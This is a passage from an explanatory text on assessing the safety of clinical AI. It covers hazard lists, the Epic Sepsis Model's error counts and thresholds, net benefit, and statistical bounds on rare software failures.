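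A fixed protocol like the one in UpDoc's product, or a limit on topics, would shrink the domain but make the chatbot less flexible, and flexibility is often the reason for using a generative model. Models have become far more capable since 2023, but that has not made their domains easier to define, because people use more capable models for a wider range of tasks.

### Hostile interference

Someone may also cause a failure on purpose. ISO 14971 covers risks from data and systems security, and Khlaaf treats a security threat as one type of hazard. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyses a healthcare assistant built on a language model and considers three outcomes: unsafe medical guidance, leaked patient records and loss of access to the service. Unsafe guidance and loss of access would probably be on the hazard list already, since either can harm a patient whatever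 the cause.

Deliberate interference mainly changes the estimate of how likely harm is. Past records may show how often accidents happen, but an attacker can strike when staff are least able to cope and cause several failures together that would rarely coincide by chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about future attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi also find that different kinds of attack often pass through a few shared points in the system, so protecting those points can block many attacks at once.

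### Why no hazard list is provably complete

The National Academies describe identifying every harm a system could cause as the heart of safety engineering. This is a sensible aim, but analysts cannot prove they have achieved it, because they would have to check their list of harms against another list they already knew to be complete.

Even experienced staff overlook ordinary failures. Shebl and colleagues followed two hospital teams that each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' incident database held 22 relevant reports from three years, and nine described failures that the teams had not listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

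*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked from the same map of tasks with the same facilitators. One group listed 61 risks in two hours of structured brainstorming, and the other listed 72 in six hours using a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the findings of earlier investigations and staff interviews.

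A method from ecology gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If the two lists shared 30 risks, about the most that the results allow, the same method gives 72 × 61 / 30, or about 146 risks in total. The lists together would contain 103, so both groups would have missed about 43. This is only an illustration, because the method assumes that every risk is equally easy to spot and that the two searches are independent, and neither is true here. The estimate also depends on how finely each group divided its risks.

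Analysts can be thorough within a model of the system and still miss hazards outside it. Hagiwara and colleagues combined five control actions with four guide phrases to get 20 questions, all of which a team can answer. They acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, yet also say that their scenarios cover the full space of relevant failures between doctor and AI. That claim can hold at most for the workflow as they drew it. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company that fitted an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the movement of the ships disabled them, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks arrived. Analysts working from a diagram of only the car, the thief and the device would have had no reason to ask about ships.

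An incomplete list also limits what a developer can claim after fixing the hazards on it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four dangerous decisions in sepsis treatment, such as giving little or no fluid and no blood-pressure drug to a patient with low blood pressure. They then retrained a treatment model with a penalty for each. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors made 21,489 of these dangerous decisions, the original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929. These counts cover only the four listed dangers, all of them doses that were too high or too low, so they don't show whether the retrained model became worse in some way that nobody had listed.

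To look for gaps, Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and sources of data. Incident reports would have shown the antibiotic teams that doses often went missing. Outsiders can help too, as when a consultant who had not taken part in that analysis noticed that the teams had forgotten allergy checks. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for writing scenarios, so that reviewers can see which ones are missing. For the sepsis alert, an analyst could also spend a few nights on the ward and note when staff silence the alert, copy values by hand or treat a patient before the computer record is updated. Teams usually stop when further searching finds little new, but the remaining hazards may be ones that none of their methods would reveal.

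## Measuring errors and converting them into harm

The hazard list for a sepsis alert will include missed cases and false alarms. To find out how often each occurs, the assessor has to run the software on many patients and compare those it flags with those who turn out to have sepsis. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems builds into its electronic health records. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated about every 15 minutes, and each hospital sets its own threshold for an alert.

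Most published figures are ratios of four counts: cases flagged, cases missed, false alarms, and patients without sepsis who triggered no alert.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct.

Researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect model.

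### Version 1 and the doctor's own orders

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent), although it raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients.

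Epic's calculations were correct, but University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how a sepsis model's accuracy changed with the scores included, using 77,582 stays at one hospital. With every score up to discharge included, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, it was 0.62. When they also removed scores from after staff had first ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In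 85 percent of cases, staff had acted before the patient met the definition. All three AUROCs are correct, but only 0.47 describes warnings that could have given staff new information.

### Version 2 in counts

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, in four US health systems. It performed better than version 1 at every site. To compare sites, they used the threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

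| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Percentages are easier to judge as counts. Of 10,000 encounters at Michigan, 410 (4.1 percent) involve sepsis. The model flags 246 of these (60 percent) and misses the other 164. It also flags about 1,630 (17 percent) of the 9,590 encounters without sepsis.

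| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Staff would therefore examine between seven and eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth and a larger share of its alerts are for patients without it. At MetroHealth's incidence, Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of only 6 percent. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review of sepsis recognition in children, describes a model tested on 537,837 emergency visits. It had an AUROC of 0.99 and a specificity of 99 percent, yet about 15 of every 16 alerts were false because severe sepsis was so rare. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van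 Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

The AUROC also depends on which patients are compared. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 in a Massachusetts hospital group, with the model's scores hidden from staff. Emergency patients who went home made up 68 percent of the encounters, and few of them had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below the patients who did. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants an alert for its wards should give more weight to the lower figure.

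### Patients left out of the count

Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the laboratory has not returned a complete blood count, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. At Michigan, the excluded patients accounted for 30.1 percent of all encounters with sepsis.

The 410 cases in the table are the remaining 69.9 percent, so the total is about 587. The other 177 patients had no usable score before they became septic. If they count as misses, the model caught 246 of 587 cases, and its sensitivity falls from 60 to 42 percent. With the same correction, sensitivity is 51 percent in Oregon, 54 percent at Emory and 48 percent at MetroHealth.

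Either figure can be right, depending on the question. The 60 percent figure describes how well the model predicts sepsis when it has the data it needs. A hospital manager who wants to know what share of all sepsis the software will catch needs the 42 percent figure. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff could see it without software, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this.

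### One stay, many predictions

The Michigan table counts each stay once, although the model produced a median of 93 scores per patient there. If a patient scored every 15 minutes crosses the threshold at 10 a.m. and stays above it until sepsis begins at 10 p.m., the table counts one success. Judging each score by whether sepsis follows within four hours would make the 32 scores from before 6 p.m. false alarms and the last 16 correct.

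When Wong and colleagues also counted this way, with a four-hour window, the predictive value fell to between 2 and 4 percent, and Michigan's sensitivity fell to 25 percent. Depending on the site, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. They would have to check only 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

Changing the time window changes which patients count as errors, even when the unit stays the same. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments. Sensitivity was 41.5 percent over the whole stay and 14.7 percent when sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert. The shorter window turned 1,703 successes into false alarms, although all of those patients had sepsis at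 some point in their stay.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that counting by patient biases the results. Their count by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, as is common in such studies, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore left out false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to produce false alarms, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Across 31,951 stays, the AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, and there were 6 false alerts for each correct one by patient and 24 by prediction.

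The AUROC of 0.62 is much worse than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for single predictions over four hours. The two studies do not measure quite the same thing, because Tuttle and colleagues used a version without local tuning and an eight-hour window, and averaged results hour by hour after admission. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the software for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for excessive alerts. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced the alert that would have come just before sepsis. On a real ward, a nurse who saw the early alert might still be watching the patient.

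The right unit depends on what happens after an alert. If the alert adds a patient to a list that a team reviews once a day, the hospital should count patients. It should count interruptions if each alert interrupts a nurse, including only those that still occur under the hospital's own muting rule.

### When the true answer is in dispute

All these counts depend on knowing which patients had sepsis. No single test can establish this, so researchers apply a definition to the records. Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores with three accepted definitions in the same 198,494 encounters. All three definitions require organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3 requires it to occur around the time when staff suspect an infection, SEP-1 also requires signs of inflammation throughout the body, and the Adult Sepsis Event also requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

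| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The predictive values are for a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but ranked patients best under SEP-1, although its alerts were correct less often under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3. Because there were so many encounters, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Sepsis-3 AUROC is narrow, from 0.89 to 0.90, but the AUROC ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. More patients would narrow the interval but would not reduce the disagreement between definitions.

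An error rate of this kind measures how often the software disagrees with a definition. This can differ from how often it is wrong about the patient, which doctors also disagree on. *When Fever Hides Fire* describes 706 children who had sepsis according to either their doctors or a set of consensus criteria, of whom only 301 had it according to both. A model that reproduced the doctors' diagnoses perfectly would still make many errors when judged by the criteria.

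When a disease is rare, even a small labelling error can distort a model's measured sensitivity. If 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, a definition that finds all 300 but mislabels 1 percent of the others adds 97 false cases. Measured against those labels, a perfect model would appear to miss the 97 and score a sensitivity of 76 percent, while a model that had learned to repeat the definition's mistakes would score 100 percent.

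The labels also hide what may be the most dangerous failure, a case of sepsis that both the software and the staff miss. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as septic only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose infection was never treated would be counted among the 7,960 whom the model correctly left alone. An alert can distort the labels in the other direction by prompting cultures and antibiotics that make a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the incidence of sepsis after the new version went live, which is reassuring, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

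Timing is also disputed. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read vignettes based on eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Clinicians reading a vignette in a sepsis survey may well suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. Still, the median successful alert at Emory came 1.9 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, which is early by that definition but might be five hours late by the clinicians' standard.

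An assessor can report the results under each plausible definition and give the most weight to the one closest to the decision. None of the three definitions exactly fits an alert that prompts treatment, because the doctor wants to know who would benefit from antibiotics now. Several doctors can help by independently reviewing a sample of records. The sample should include patients who received neither an alert nor treatment, because no other check will find the cases that everyone missed.

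### Setting the threshold from the costs

Once the cases are counted, the hospital has to choose a threshold. A lower one catches more sepsis and raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If staff do nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. If they act, it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is better when

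p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, staff should act when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. With a factor of twenty, the threshold is just under 5 percent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) also works backward from the threshold to the factor. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

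The harm of missing a case is the harm that treatment would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the disease. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1 percent of patients. The drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient whose risk is 10 percent, since a tenth of that is 1 percent. Treatment is justified only above this threshold. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 percent. If the drug did nothing, it would not be justified at any level of risk.

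Reasonable people will choose different ratios. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5 to 40 percent, so some considered a missed cancer 19 times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, and others only 1.5 times as bad. An evaluation should therefore cover a range of ratios.

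The formula also needs a probability, and Epic's score is not one. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent risk have the disease. The AUROC cannot reveal poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every prediction by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40 percent risk would appear to have a 4 percent risk and might go untreated. A hospital that wants to act at a 10 percent risk must use its own patients' data to find out which score corresponds to that risk.

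### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the counts and the cost ratio in one figure. For *n* patients and a threshold probability *t*, it is

net benefit = (true alerts / n) − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 10 percent, the last factor is 1/9, so nine false alerts offset one true alert. Michigan's counts per 10,000 encounters give 246 − 1,630/9, or about 65. The alert is therefore worth as much as a system that finds 65 cases with no false alarms. The figure is 0 if there is no alert and nobody is treated, and 410 − 9,590/9, or about −656, if staff treat all 10,000 patients as septic.

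Whether the alert helps depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is only four times as bad, the alert scores 246 − 1,630/4, or about −162, and the hospital would do better without it. The break-even ratio is 1,630/246, or 6.6. Above a ratio of about 49, treating everyone beats the alert, because its 164 misses outweigh the 7,960 false alarms it avoids. These calculations keep Michigan's threshold score at 14. In practice, the hospital would raise the threshold if false alarms mattered more to it and lower it if misses did. A decision curve shows the net benefit as the threshold changes in this way. Dutta and colleagues' curve showed a benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms matter little.

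Analysts have to estimate the harm of a false alert for the same unit they use to count alerts. With 24 false alerts for each correct one, as in the count by prediction, alerting is justified only if a miss is at least 24 times as bad as one false alert. That many false alerts may be acceptable if each takes a nurse half a minute, but hardly if each leads to a course of antibiotics.

### From errors to injuries

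The net benefit of 65 cases is relative to a hospital where nobody treats sepsis unless the software raises an alert. In a real hospital, staff find most cases themselves. In the 2021 study of version 1, the model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look at 38 alerts to find one such patient.

An estimate of the deaths that an alert prevents therefore needs more than the error counts:

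deaths averted = cases flagged × share that staff would otherwise treat late × share in which the alert speeds treatment × fall in the risk of death.

For a rough illustration, we can apply the 22 percent from version 1 to Michigan's 246 flagged cases, which gives 54 patients, and assume that the alert speeds treatment by three hours for half of them. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay with a 4 percent increase in mortality. In the 2026 study, 7.2 percent of Michigan's patients with sepsis died in hospital, so treatment three hours sooner would lower the risk to about 6.4 percent. That would avert about 0.2 deaths per 10,000 encounters. Under more hopeful assumptions, where the alert speeds treatment by six hours for all 54 patients and their risk of death is twice as high, it would avert 1.6.

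The false alarms also cause harm. If one in twenty leads to a needless course of antibiotics, that makes about 82 courses, or between 50 and 400 for each death averted. The range is wide because hardly anyone has measured the inputs, and the 4 percent may not reflect the effect of treatment at all. Even so, doctors can debate whether averting one death justifies 50 or 400 needless courses, which they cannot do with an AUROC.

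The 22 percent may be too low for version 2. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the median successful alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for the Sepsis-3 definition did not drop when they removed predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order.

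Trials avoid the chain of assumptions by comparing patients with and without the alert, and they show that a higher AUROC does not always mean a larger benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which an early warning, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the warning came from Epic's model and was hidden from staff in the comparison group. The study appeared before version 2, so the saving of about 40 minutes came with the earlier model, which had performed poorly elsewhere. The review also covers a trial in a Thai hospital, where a model with an AUROC of 0.93 cut the median time from 50 to 46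 minutes. Doctors there were already fast, so the better model could save little time.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of alerts in four children's emergency departments. With the alerts, 39.0 percent of patients received antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9 percent without them. The rate of shock did not differ either, although staff said they valued the tool.

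The evidence on deaths is more favourable but less reliable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pools many studies, associates electronic alerts with a 22 percent lower risk of death. Dutta and colleagues explain how such a result can mislead, using a before-and-after study of Epic's model that reported 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis. Hospitals that introduce an alert also look harder for sepsis and so diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die one year, and the next year staff also record 50 mild cases who all survive, mortality falls from 20 to 13 percent even though the number of deaths is unchanged.

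### Reading a reported performance figure

These questions apply to any system that flags cases, in medicine or elsewhere:

1. Do the tested cases match the intended use, or do easy cases inflate the result?
2. How did the testers define a true case, and could a case that everyone missed count as one?
3. Whom did they leave out, and what is the sensitivity if those cases count as misses?
4. Does the figure count people, stays or single alerts, and how soon must the event follow?
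5. Does it include predictions from after staff had already acted?
6. How many true cases were there? Van Calster and colleagues cite an early rule of at least 100 to 200, though newer methods calculate the number for each study.
7. What are the four counts per 10,000 at the incidence in your own setting?
8. Is there a calibration plot? Without one, a score of 10 may not mean a 10 percent risk.
9. Who chose the threshold, and what cost ratio does it imply? A threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity treats the two as equally important, which is rarely true in medicine.
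10. Does the system have a higher net benefit than the realistic alternatives across a range of cost ratios? Accuracy cannot answer this, and neither can the F1 score, which ignores everyone whom the model correctly left alone.
11. What would staff have done without the system, and has anyone measured a change in treatment or in harm?

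## Putting an upper limit on rare failures

Sepsis models fail often enough that researchers can count the failures. Other failures are serious but too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. Suppose a hospital uses software to set 200 insulin doses a day, and a failure is a dose large enough to kill. After 1,000 doses without a failure, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be one in 2,000. Software with that rate would get through 1,000 doses without a failure about 61 percent of the time. No test can show that the true rate is zero, but the assessor can calculate how high it might still be.

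### Three divided by the number of tests

Engineers call each occasion on which a system has to act a demand. The failure probability per demand, *p*, is the chance that the system fails dangerously on one of them. If the demands are independent, the system passes one with probability 1 − *p* and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence limit is the value of *p* at which such an unbroken run would have only a 5 percent chance:

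(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. At 99 percent confidence it is 4.6/n.

To show that fatal doses are rarer than one in 10,000, the hospital therefore needs 30,000 doses without a failure, which would take 150 days. For one in a million, it needs 3 million doses without a failure, which would take about 41 years.

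In the classical statement, 95 percent confidence means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). If 100 companies each submit software that fails once in 10,000 doses, about five will pass the 30,000-dose test by luck. People often misread the 95 percent as the probability that a particular product meets the limit, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

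The limit is also an average over all the cases. If 1 percent of the doses go to patients with kidney failure, the test contains only 300 such doses, and the limit for those patients is one in 100. Small test sets can't establish a low limit. Wu and colleagues' study of medical advice used 100 real cases, so the lowest limit it could have established was about 3 percent, even for a model that made no severe errors.

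### What one failure does

If one fatal dose occurs, the limit becomes the value of *p* at which there is a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one failure. That is about 4.7/n, so one failure in 30,000 doses raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 in 10,000. The table shows how many doses the hospital needs for a limit of one in 10,000.

| Failures in the test | Limit | Doses needed | Days at 200 a day |
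|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 | 237 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 315 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 | 388 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the tester instead plans to stop at 30,000 doses if there have been no failures, and otherwise to continue to 47,400 and allow one failure in total. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 doses then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

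A test that allows no failures also rejects a lot of good software. A product that fails once in 20,000 doses fails half as often as the target allows, but it has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 doses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for planning a test in which some failures are likely. For a system that fails at half the permitted rate, and a margin of error also equal to half that rate, the formula gives about 77,000 tests.

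Most AI systems fail in testing more than once and in more than one way. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, assume that a developer can repair or plan for the known kinds of failure, and ask how likely the next test session is to reveal a new kind. Ecologists face the same problem when estimating the chance of finding a new species. The classical estimate is the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance of a new kind is about 1.2 percent. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper limit that holds however often the developer checks the results and whenever testing stops. On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than the ones they derived from the classical estimate.

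The method still requires many observations. If no failure has appeared yet, any failure would be a new kind, so no valid 95 percent limit can be lower than 3/n. The limit also applies only to how often new kinds of failure occur, not to how much harm they do.

### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers use such limits to grade safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for functions such as shutting down an overheating reactor vessel. It has one scale for functions that act on demand and another for those that run continuously. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the failure-free record needed to claim each level at 95 percent confidence.

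| Level | Failure probability per demand | Demands without failure | Failure probability per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

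A single copy would take about 34,000 years to run for 300 million hours, and 1,000 copies would take 34 years.

The standard sets these figures for the whole safety function, including its hardware. It recommends development methods for the software but does not require a measured failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, object that the software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it carries out. They think developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets this requirement, but know of very few who have.

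### Over a million years of testing

Aircraft controls have to meet stricter targets still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA researchers, calculated what it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, this target means an average of 10 / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester with one copy would expect to wait that long for the first failure. More copies shorten the wait in proportion:

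| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that systems of this kind are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. These times are also only the average wait for one failure, so testing for that long proves little. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence requires testing for three times as long with no failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

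As developers repair faults, they can try to project the improvement instead of waiting to observe it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission target requires 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the program's trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet this target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

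Fixing faults brings diminishing returns because developers find the frequent ones early. The remaining faults are hard to find, and removing them improves the program very little. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites data on IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each have shown up only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently, because the wait depends on how many inputs a system receives in use and how long each one takes to test. A system that acts once a day receives on average 0.42 inputs in ten hours, so the same target allows one failure in about 420 million inputs. A computer can test that many in 1.3 years if each takes a tenth of a second. At the same speed, testing would take 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 1,900 years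 for one that receives one a minute. Butler and Finelli did not expect the exception to help much, since systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to determine whether each answer is correct.

### Medical decisions and the cost of checking

Many medical systems are slow in this sense. The insulin software acts 200 times a day, so it would take 41 years to handle 3 million cases, but a computer could replay that many stored cases in three and a half days. Checking the answers is the difficult part. If a doctor needs five minutes to judge whether a dose was dangerous, 3 million cases would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years. Checking 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, which a group of hospitals could manage.

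A simple program can pick out doses above a fixed ceiling, but a dose that suits one patient may kill another. Old records also don't show what would have happened after a dose that nobody gave, and replaying them leaves out the nurse who might have questioned the dose. For rare diseases there may not be enough records. In a country with 500 new patients a year, it would take 60 years to collect records from 30,000 patients.

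But few medical decisions need a failure rate of one in a billion. A sepsis alert that missed fewer than one case in 100 would greatly improve on doctors' record, and testing it on 300 septic patients without a miss would be enough to show this. The number of test cases becomes impractical when a single failure is likely to kill and the system makes millions of decisions.

### Starting from what the assessor believes

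Unlike confidence limits, Bayesian methods take account of what the assessor knew before the test. The assessor first states a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then shifts probability towards the rates that make the test results most likely.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach in 1993 to ask what a clean record is worth to someone with no strong beliefs beforehand. As Littlewood summarises the answer, a system that has run for a certain time without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again without one. The equivalent for separate demands is easy to calculate. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, then after *k* successes the chance that the next *m* demands all succeed is

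(k + 1) / (k + m + 1).

After *k* cases without a failure, the chance that the next *m* cases will also have none is about one half when *m* equals *k*. For a 99 percent chance, *k* has to be about 99 times *m*, so a hospital that wants to be 99 percent sure of a year without a fatal dose first needs about 99 years without one.

An assessor who wants to claim more from the same tests must already have believed much of the claim before testing, and needs evidence for that belief. Developers often cite the quality of their methods as evidence. Littlewood argues that little data links any method to failure rates in use, and that even good data would describe the average product and leave uncertainty about the one being assessed.

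Conservative Bayesian inference is for assessors who can justify a few statements about the failure rate but not a whole prior. Among all the priors that agree with those statements, the analyst finds the one least favourable to the claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75 percent sure that some software fails at most once in 100,000 demands and has to show that it fails at most once in 10,000.

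The least favourable prior puts the 75 percent at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate that still counts as good. It puts the other 25 percent just above one in 10,000, because software that only narrowly misses the target is the hardest to catch. After *n* demands without failure, the assessor's confidence in the target is

0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This comes to 88 percent after 10,000 demands, 95 percent after about 20,500 and 98 percent after 30,000. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 32,700 demands to reach 95 percent, and one who starts at 10 percent needs about 57,100. Good evidence from before the test can therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, but in this example by much less than a factor of ten.

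Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved a more general version, with any number of such statements and observed failures, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They assessed the chance that the next *m* demands all succeed. With the flat prior in the formula above, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 succeed. They then kept only the weights which that prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000). Under the least favourable prior with those three weights, reaching the same 99 percent chance takes 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many.

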